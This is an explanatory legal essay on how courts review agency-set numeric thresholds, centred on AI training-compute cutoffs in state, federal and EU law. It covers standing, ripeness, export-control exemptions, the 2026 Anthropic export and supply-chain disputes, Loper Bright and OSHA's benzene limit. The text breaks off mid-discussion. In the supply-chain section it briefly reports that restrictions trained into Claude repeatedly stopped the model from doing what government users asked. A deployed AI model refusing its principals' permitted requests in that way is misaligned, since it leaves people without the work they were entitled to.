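# Judicial Review of Agency Threshold Choices Under Scientific Uncertainty

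## What a numeric threshold is and how it comes before a court

A numeric threshold is a cutoff that decides whether a legal duty or limit applies. Regulators set thresholds for the concentration of a pollutant in the air, the market share that one company may hold and, since 2023, the computing power used to train an AI model. The science behind the number is often unsettled. Companies bound by a threshold can ask a court to set it aside. In judicial review, the court checks whether the agency acted within the law and had reasons for its choice.

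California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a typical threshold. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose largest model took slightly fewer operations to train has neither duty.

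A model just above the threshold of 10^26 operations poses nearly the same risk as one just below it. The dangers that California's lawmakers had in mind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, grow gradually if they grow with computing power at all. Evidence may show that one limit is far too loose and another far too strict, but it seldom identifies a single figure between them. The same difficulty arises in setting a limit for a pollutant that does a little more harm at every higher dose. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writes that the current AI definitions have "no strong technical basis". California's legislature partly conceded the point in its findings for SB 53, where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future.

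A law still needs a clear line. Without a definition, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, some companies would overcomply out of caution and others would break the law without meaning to. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those are good reasons for a sharp threshold based on something countable, but they don't justify choosing 10^26 over twice 10^26, and a challenger's lawyers will press the point.

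### Who writes the number

A legislature can put the number in the statute, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Such a number is slow to change and hard to challenge in court. A court can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution, or a state statute that conflicts with federal law, but it does not ask whether the legislators explained their number. The tests described below apply to agencies.

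A legislature can also let an agency set the number by rule. The clearest way is an express delegation, in which the statute tells the agency to define a term or set a number itself. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, give the example of the federal pesticide statute, under which a "pest" includes any organism the agency's Administrator declares to be one. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to this model for AI. Its final version set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and let a state agency choose a new figure from 2027. It also excluded any model that cost $100 million or less to train, and only a new statute could have changed that sum.

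Some schemes fall between the two. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would set the threshold at 10^26 in the statute and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. New York's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement it. An agency can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it, so the New York office could probably specify how developers must count operations, but it could not change the threshold to 10^27.

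Guidance is quicker. An agency publishes a document explaining how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, and it can revise that document at will. But guidance does not bind anyone. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that a binding definition must by default go through rulemaking, which typically means that the agency first takes public comments on a proposal. If an agency treats a figure in its guidance as binding anyway, affected companies can argue that it made a rule without following the required steps.

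Lastly, an agency can make a designation, a decision that a particular company, product or model falls within a regulated class. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, case by case, because of what the model can do (Sexton 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). California and New York have no equivalent.

### From a proposed rule to a courtroom

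In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules. The usual procedure is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone. It must then consider them and publish the final rule with an explanation. Van Arsdale and Frazier collected estimates from several agencies of how long this takes. The estimates ranged from six months to more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 at the Department of Transportation. An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause", such as an urgent matter of national security, and Congress can write a faster procedure into a particular statute.

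A reviewing court normally considers only the record, which consists of the evidence, the comments and the agency's reasoning. An agency that finds a better study after issuing a rule cannot use it to defend the rule, and a company that withheld its best data during the comment period will struggle to introduce it later.

A challenger usually begins with a petition for review, which asks a court to examine the agency's action. Many statutes send these petitions straight to a federal court of appeals. Where the statute names no court, the challenger sues in a federal district court under the APA. The APA does not cover state agencies, so New York's courts would review a rule from the New York office under New York law.

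The court then applies arbitrary-and-capricious review under section 706(2)(A) of the APA, deciding whether the agency reasonably explained what it did. Open Casebook's *Review of Agency Determinations of Policy* gives the example of an aviation regulator that has clear authority to choose among several safety technologies but must still give reasons for the one it mandates. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said the inquiry must be "searching and careful" but also narrow, and that judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's. Lower courts have argued ever since about how to do both. The demanding version is called hard-look review.

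In the European Union, a company brings an action for annulment before the EU courts in Luxembourg. When the contested act rests on a complex technical judgment, the judges look for a manifest error of assessment. They annul the act on that ground only if the assessment is implausible or omits relevant factors.

Both tests involve deference, which means that a court accepts an agency's reasonable judgment even if the judge might have decided differently. The agency does not have to prove that its number is the best one.

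### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want to regulate. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *Legal Considerations* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

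The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or parts of words into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

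Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

That is about 10^26, but SB 53 covers only models above 10^26, and this one falls 1 percent short. With 34 trillion tokens it would reach 1.02 × 10^26 and the law would apply. California and New York also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total, so the developer of the 33-trillion-token model can use another 10^24 operations to refine it before it reaches the threshold.

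The formula is a rule of thumb, and its error can easily exceed 1 percent. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers adjust it by counting only the active parameters. Neither state's definition includes a formula or a margin of error, so the legal status of a model close to the threshold may depend on the counting method. If an agency prescribed a method, someone could challenge that choice too.

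### Where 10^26 came from, and where it is now

The figure entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order described the models of concern by their performance at tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for its reporting duties and update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025.

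President Trump had revoked the order the month before. Three state legislatures have since written the order's threshold into statute, although its drafters had meant for an agency to replace that number.

New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by their compute. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the compute test with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act's definition of a frontier model now matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi,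 Ridgway and colleagues single out as a significant step beyond the other two states (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and safety-framework duties start a year after the rest of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

No federal statute yet sets a compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws but adds a $50 million revenue floor, below which a company would not count as a frontier developer. The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would probably suspend much of the three state laws. On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which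 Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as part of the same framework. The bill keeps 10^26 and sorts developers into tiers by spending as well as revenue. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the tiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. It had not received a full House vote by mid-September, when Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor.

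| Measure | Training compute | Who bears the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Amendment signed March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
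| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | More than 10^26, for developers with over $50 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Discussion draft, released June 4, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10^26 | Large tier: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large tier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced and referred to committees July 23, 2026 |
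| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption the developer can rebut | Providers of models with systemic risk | In force; duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025 |

The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds changes who is covered. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, while only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. For 2030, Epoch projected 239 models above the higher threshold. A threshold chosen to cover a few systems may therefore come to cover a couple of hundred without anyone deciding that it should.

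Among the laws already in force, only the EU's lets an executive body change the figure. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a binding measure that adjusts non-essential parts of a law. The Great American AI Act draft would have a federal center write yearly recommendations but leave the 10^26 figure to Congress. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce make rules on matters such as when a modification to a model is "substantial". If a bill like this passes, the first American lawsuit over a federal compute rule may well concern what counts toward the total rather than the 10^26 figure, which the court could not review.

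## Checking whether a US court can hear the challenge

A court decides whether it can hear a case before it reviews the agency's threshold. Government lawyers often start with this question because winning on it ends the lawsuit without a defense of the threshold. The answer depends mainly on who set the threshold and in what kind of document, but also on who is suing and how long they waited.

### Numbers in a statute

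A challenger to a number in a statute has to rely mainly on the constitution. Most constitutional challenges to economic regulation face rational basis review, under which a court upholds a law if it can think of any reasonable grounds for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required some cable systems to get a local franchise and exempted others, depending on whether the buildings they served had a common owner. The Court added that legislators may act on rational speculation, without evidence. A developer could therefore prove that California's 10^26 threshold has no technical basis and still lose, because legislators might reasonably have thought that only rich companies train models that large and that those companies can afford the paperwork.

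A challenger has a stronger argument under the First Amendment, because SB 53 makes developers publish safety reports. Courts can apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels speech, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to a state law that made large social media platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court held that X would probably win. Under strict scrutiny, a judge could ask whether the 10^26 threshold covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones. California would reply that safety reports are factual commercial disclosures, for which the Supreme Court has allowed a much looser test since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The reports contain many facts,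 but also a developer's opinions about how dangerous its product might be, so it is hard to predict which test a court would choose.

Suing California's Department of Technology would not help. Its yearly review of the definition produces only a recommendation, which changes nobody's duties until the legislature acts on it. In a similar case, *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Secretary of Commerce had reported census totals to the President. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review the report under the APA because the President still had to act on it. A California court applying state law would probably reason the same way.

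A developer can still contest how the statute applies to its own model. If California's Attorney General seeks a penalty for a missing report, the developer can argue that training took fewer than 10^26 operations. The court would then have to decide which operations count toward that threshold.

### Numbers in rules and guidance

A number in an agency's final rule gets full APA review. The court can ask whether the statute allowed the number, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it gave adequate reasons.

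Guidance is harder to challenge. A court will usually review it only if it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision fixes rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The document's label does not determine whether it is final. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, addressed this question in *Safe Extensions, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2007), in an opinion by Judge Tatel.

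Safe Extensions made adjustable metal bases for runway lights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets specifications for such equipment in advisory circulars. From 1970 to 2005, every light base had to be set in concrete or grout and pass a torque test, which checks whether the base turns under a strong force. In 2005 the FAA dropped the test for a competing design, the fixed base. In May 2006 it required adjustable bases to pass the test freestanding. Two installers told the agency that no adjustable base could pass this version of the test, and that fixed bases would fail it too. The FAA kept the requirement in its next circular, in October 2006, and the company petitioned for review.

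The FAA argued that the circular imposed no legal obligation on anyone. Tatel called this "absurd". Nearly all public airports took federal money and so had to buy from a list of approved products, which excluded any base that failed the test. He distinguished an earlier case in which the FAA had only warned about a repair company's mistakes. The warnings hurt the company's business, but its customers remained free to hire it.

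The agency also argued that its record was too thin for a court to review. The judges rejected this because any agency could then escape review by keeping no record. They also rejected the argument that Congress had left the matter entirely to the FAA's discretion. The statute authorized standards that the agency found "necessary for safety", and the judges thought a court could apply that phrase. An AI statute that required an agency to identify models posing a serious risk to public safety would probably also give a court a standard it could apply.

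On the merits, the court easily found the circular arbitrary and capricious. The FAA's only evidence was one employee's written reply to the installers, with no drawings, test results or failure reports to support it. The installers, who had put in thousands of adjustable bases, knew of no problems in the field. No statute required the FAA to take public comments on the circular, but the agency still needed substantial evidence for its decision.

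Suppose the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance recommending extra tests for any model above 10^27 operations. Because a developer could ignore the advice, a court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over it. If federal purchasing rules later limited agencies to buying models that had passed those tests, the same threshold would determine who could sell to the government, and the developer could rely on *Safe Extensions*.

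### Who can sue, and when

A challenger needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a court can remedy. A company that must obey the threshold rarely has trouble showing this. Companies that the threshold doesn't bind can sometimes sue too. Safe Extensions had standing because the circular would have destroyed the market for its product, even though the FAA's statute regulated airports and not manufacturers. The company also had to pass the zone-of-interests test by showing that the statute at least arguably protected or regulated its interest. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emission rules that bound carmakers, because the rules aimed to reduce fuel sales.

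A cloud company that lost business because of a compute threshold could make a similar argument. Someone who thinks the threshold is too high to protect the public would find that argument much harder to make. Environmental groups can often point to a member who lives downwind of a factory, but the danger from an undertested AI model falls on almost everyone. Courts tend to treat an injury that everyone shares and that may never happen as a matter for legislators. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to push an AI threshold up than down.

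The dispute must also be ripe. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court asked whether the issues were fit for a decision and how much the parties would suffer by waiting. It let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before any enforcement, because they had to pay for new labels at once or risk prosecution. A developer planning a training run above a new compute threshold faces the same choice, but one whose largest model used a hundredth of the threshold amount would probably have to wait.

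Filing deadlines depend on the statute, and many statutes, including the FAA's, allow only 60 days after the agency acts. Safe Extensions missed that deadline, because the freestanding test first appeared in the May circular and the company filed in December. The FAA had not noticed, but the judges raised the problem and asked both sides for evidence. The company produced sworn statements that FAA officials had told people to ignore the May circular and wait for the next one. The statute allowed late filing on "reasonable grounds", and the court accepted the officials' advice as such grounds. Many review statutes contain no such exception, so a company should usually file by the deadline even if it is still negotiating with the agency.

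If no special deadline applies, a general federal statute gives the challenger six years to sue. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this period starts when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. In 2011, the Federal Reserve had capped the fee that large banks could collect from merchants on a debit-card payment at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the price. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and sued in 2021, arguing that the cap was too high. The government had argued that the time to sue ran out in 2017, before the truck stop existed.

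Under that decision, an AI company that first came under a 2027 compute rule in 2033 could challenge it until 2039. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from the date of the rule. The Court distinguished such statutes. A newcomer who misses such a deadline generally has to ask the agency to amend the threshold or, where the statute permits, contest it as a defense to enforcement.

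### A classified benchmark in a voluntary scheme

Much of this changes when national security is involved. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, officials will use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a capability threshold, a cutoff based on what a model can do on specified tests, but the public does not know the tests or the cutoff. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

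A challenger would struggle to find an action that a court could review. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin* that the President is not an agency under the APA, so nobody can bring an arbitrary-and-capricious claim against the order itself. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who decides which models qualify, does work for an agency. But the scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. Formally, a finding that its model is covered has less legal effect than the FAA's runway circular.

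Secrecy makes a challenge harder. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers will receive their results only "as appropriate", and concludes that they have limited ability to challenge a finding. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but the developer's lawyers might have to argue about a score without knowing it or the cutoff.

The strongest reply is that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad release in July. It also reports that officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Londoño (2026), writing from the other side of politics in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complains that companies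 have no public standard to meet and no way to appeal.

Pressure of that kind may not satisfy a court, because a developer that fears retaliation can't point to a definite legal barrier. Safe Extensions could point to a funding condition that legally prevented airports from buying its product. The developer's case would be stronger if the government attached a legal consequence to the finding. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, but Congress has largely closed that field to APA review.

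### The exemption for export controls

The Department of Commerce runs most civilian export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. With two exceptions, 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions under the Act from most of the APA, including section 553, which contains the notice-and-comment procedure, and sections 701 to 706, which contain the right to judicial review and the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

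The exceptions concern civil penalties. A company that exports without a license can get a hearing before an administrative law judge if Commerce tries to fine it, but it cannot use the APA to challenge the license requirement in advance. According to the National Academies, enforcement actions under the previous export statute were also far easier to get reviewed than purely administrative decisions.

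Commerce has already used this power to set a compute threshold. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. If the rule had survived, a court could not have applied the ordinary test of whether the agency had explained its choice of 10^26.

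Courts can still hear constitutional claims when a statute bars review of the decision itself. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a presidential order had forced a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred review of the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit heard a due process claim and held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A developer could ask for the same, which would get it an explanation but not a ruling on whether the threshold was reasonable.

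A challenger can also claim that officials acted beyond their legal authority, but the Supreme Court narrowed such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must show that the agency acted entirely outside its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared these claims to a Hail Mary pass. A claim may fail even if the agency misread its statute.

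### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. The letter named two models and set no threshold that another developer could check its own model against. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*,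 calls it "standardless", though he considers export control law a plausible basis for acting.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems in the letter's text. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreign nationals. Commerce's power over foreigners inside the United States depends on a "release" of technology or source code to them, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the weights or the code. Commerce also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

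The government can respond that access to Fable may give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's replies, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein adds that a model's replies might themselves be "technology" if they contain information needed to build something that the regulations control, such as cyberattack software. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. The argument against Commerce is good, but a court bound by the *Texas* test would also need to find that Commerce had violated a specific prohibition.

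Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The order did not bind Legion or target American companies, so Legion's standing depends on showing that Anthropic's decision to cut off all users was a predictable result of the order.

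Commerce lifted the order on June 30, a week after Legion filed. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The government can now argue that the case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to remedy. Legion's best answer is *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had taken a man off the No Fly List while his lawsuit was pending, and the Supreme Court let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. No ruling in Legion's case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

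### The supply-chain ruling

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced a decision under a statute that allows judicial review. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company's products posed a supply-chain risk, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) excluded them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit and bars review in any other court.

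On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that asks a court to suspend a security threshold should expect the same comparison.

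The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation. The court rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly given notice, reasons and a chance to respond. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation.

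The judges looked at evidence, and the department had more of it than the FAA had in *Safe Extensions*. But they also read the statute broadly. Congress defined supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority found that Anthropic's restrictions met this definition even though they were not secret. Judge Henderson, who had been on the *Safe Extensions* panel, dissented.

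A federal district court in California had reached the opposite result in August, on a parallel designation under a different statute. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The judge noted that right after the challenged actions, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and telling the company that they were "very close". A department would be unlikely to do this with a company it suspected of sabotage. The contrast suggests that evidence of pretext may help a challenger more than a technical argument about risk.

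Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, which was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if the ruling stands, it concerns what the military buys. A proposal in Just Security would have courts defer heavily when the government decides which tools to use in its own military systems, and much less when it imposes a legal sanction that affects other people's dealings. No court has to follow that distinction, but under it, a compute threshold that bound every private developer would be closer to the sanction, and the agency could not defend it just by invoking national security.

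## Sorting legal questions from judgments left to the agency

Once a court can hear the challenge, it must decide who had the power to settle the disputed point. Suppose a statute regulated "frontier models" and an agency set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer might object that a model of that size is no longer near the frontier. If the objection concerns the meaning of "frontier", the judge decides it independently and may disagree with the agency. If Congress left the choice to the agency, the judge asks only whether the agency stayed within its authority and chose reasonably. The agency is much more likely to win under the second test, so each side tries to describe the dispute in a way that leads to the test it prefers.

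### What *Loper Bright* left to agencies

For forty years, it mattered less whether a choice was described as a legal question or an agency judgment, because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The National Marine Fisheries Service had made herring boats pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute provided for industry-paid observers in certain other fisheries but did not mention herring, and the lower courts deferred to the agency. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the APA requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves. An ambiguous statute still has a best reading, and a court may not adopt a different one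 because an agency prefers it.

Roberts added that some statutes, on their best reading, give the agency discretion. Congress can do this by delegating expressly, by letting an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides where the agency's authority ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. He noted that the APA requires deferential review of agency policymaking and factfinding.

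One of his examples of express delegation would suit an AI statute well. Companies must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Congress could likewise regulate frontier models "as defined by regulations". A court would still enforce the outer limit of the agency's authority. If the agency chose 10^20 operations, which a single high-end chip can perform in a few days, a judge could fairly conclude that it had defined something other than a frontier model.

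Flexible statutory terms also give an agency discretion, but they can impose duties too. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which Roberts cited in *Loper Bright*, the statute let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court held that the agency could not make that finding without considering cost. According to a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the cases cited in *Loper Bright* offer less guidance on delegation than lawyers had hoped. Lower courts will have to work out how much discretion a word like "significant" or "serious" gives an agency when the statute does not direct the agency to define it.

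The decision's reach is also uncertain. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?* argues that courts may still defer under statutes with their own review clauses, because Roberts relied on the APA. For 21 kinds of air-pollution rule, the Clean Air Act replaces the APA's clause with one that does not tell courts to decide all questions of law. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless applied *Loper Bright* to a Clean Air Act rule in 2024, with little analysis. If the article is right, Congress could tell courts to defer to an AI agency's reading of its statute. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would probably find that unconstitutional, but the majority did not decide the question.

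### Grocery stores and small motors

A 1990 law set up a voluntary scheme for grocery stores to display nutrition information for raw produce and fish. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to make the scheme mandatory if stores were not in "substantial compliance". Congress told the FDA to define that term by regulation, but specified that compliance was not substantial if "a significant number of retailers" failed to take part. The FDA also had to consider the size and market share of the complying stores.

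The FDA set the threshold at 60 percent of the stores it surveyed. A store complied if it gave information for at least 90 percent of the relevant produce and 90 percent of the fish. Consumer groups sued because they thought 60 percent was too low. In *Arent v. Shalala* (1995), the D.C. Circuit upheld both numbers in an opinion by Chief Judge Edwards. No one disputed that the FDA had authority to define the term, so he asked only whether it had used that authority reasonably.

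The FDA had noted that stores with at least $2 million in annual sales were 18 percent of all food stores but made 81.5 percent of grocery sales. Given the mix of stores in its survey of about 2,000, the agency reasoned that the industry could not reach 60 percent unless many large chains took part. This argument depended on the sample, because smaller stores were 82 percent of stores nationally and could have reached 60 percent on their own. The 10 percent allowance for each store covered accidents such as a fallen placard, and using a fixed figure kept surveyors from being stricter in one store than in another. The FDA's reasoning did not prove that 60 percent was better than 65, and the court did not require it to.

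Judge Wald agreed with the result but would have used *Chevron*. She saw the consumer groups' argument that the statute did not permit a 60 percent threshold as a claim about what the statute means. In 1995 the FDA received deference under either approach. After *Loper Bright*, her approach could lead a judge to decide independently whether 60 percent is "substantial". The FDA would still have a good argument, because Congress had told it to define that term.

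The Department of Energy had no such instruction for the term "small electric motor". The statute that authorized efficiency standards and testing requirements for these motors defined them by reference to frame sizes in an industry publication, not by power. In 2010 the department issued a rule applying the term to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. *Legal Considerations* recounts that in 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and deferred to the department under *Chevron*.

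A court hearing that case for the first time today would compare the two readings and choose the better one. Data on how much electricity a 3-horsepower motor wastes would help the department only a little, because the dispute would be about what Congress meant by "small". The department could argue that power to set standards for small motors implies power to say which motors are small. *Legal Considerations* says this argument would probably be weaker than the *Chevron* argument that won in 2011. The 2011 ruling is fairly safe, since Roberts wrote that overruling *Chevron* did not reopen the cases courts had decided under it.

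"Substantial" is no more precise than "small", but the FDA's number is safer because a clause in the statute required the FDA to choose it. *Legal Considerations* discusses a hypothetical AI statute that covers any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Training methods improve, so fewer operations would produce the same performance each year, and an agency might publish an updated figure. If no clause authorized these updates, a developer could challenge each one as a misreading of the statute. A clause that mentioned only the compute figure might be too narrow if the agency later wanted to measure something else.

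### The benzene case

An agency with clear authority to set a threshold can still lose on a question of law if it skips a finding that the statute requires. This happened to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when it regulated benzene. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm because benzene causes leukemia.

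Almost all the evidence linking benzene to leukemia came from much higher exposures. Turkish shoemakers who developed the disease had breathed 150 to 650 ppm. A government study of two Ohio factories found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, five times the expected number. It at first suggested that exposures had mostly stayed below 15 ppm, but old inspection reports then showed that levels at one factory had at times reached hundreds of ppm. A Dow Chemical study did find three leukemia deaths, against an expected 0.2, among workers who had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But those three had probably also worked with other substances that may cause cancer.

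Under its policy for carcinogens, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not try to prove that 10 ppm was dangerous. The government's research institute for workplace safety had first picked the 1 ppm figure for vinyl chloride, because simple instruments could detect little below that level, and later recommended it for benzene. OSHA estimated that employers would spend $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year operating costs. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result.

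The Occupational Safety and Health Act required the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best assured, "to the extent feasible", that no employee would suffer material harm to health. It also defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The government relied on the first clause and treated the second as close to meaningless.

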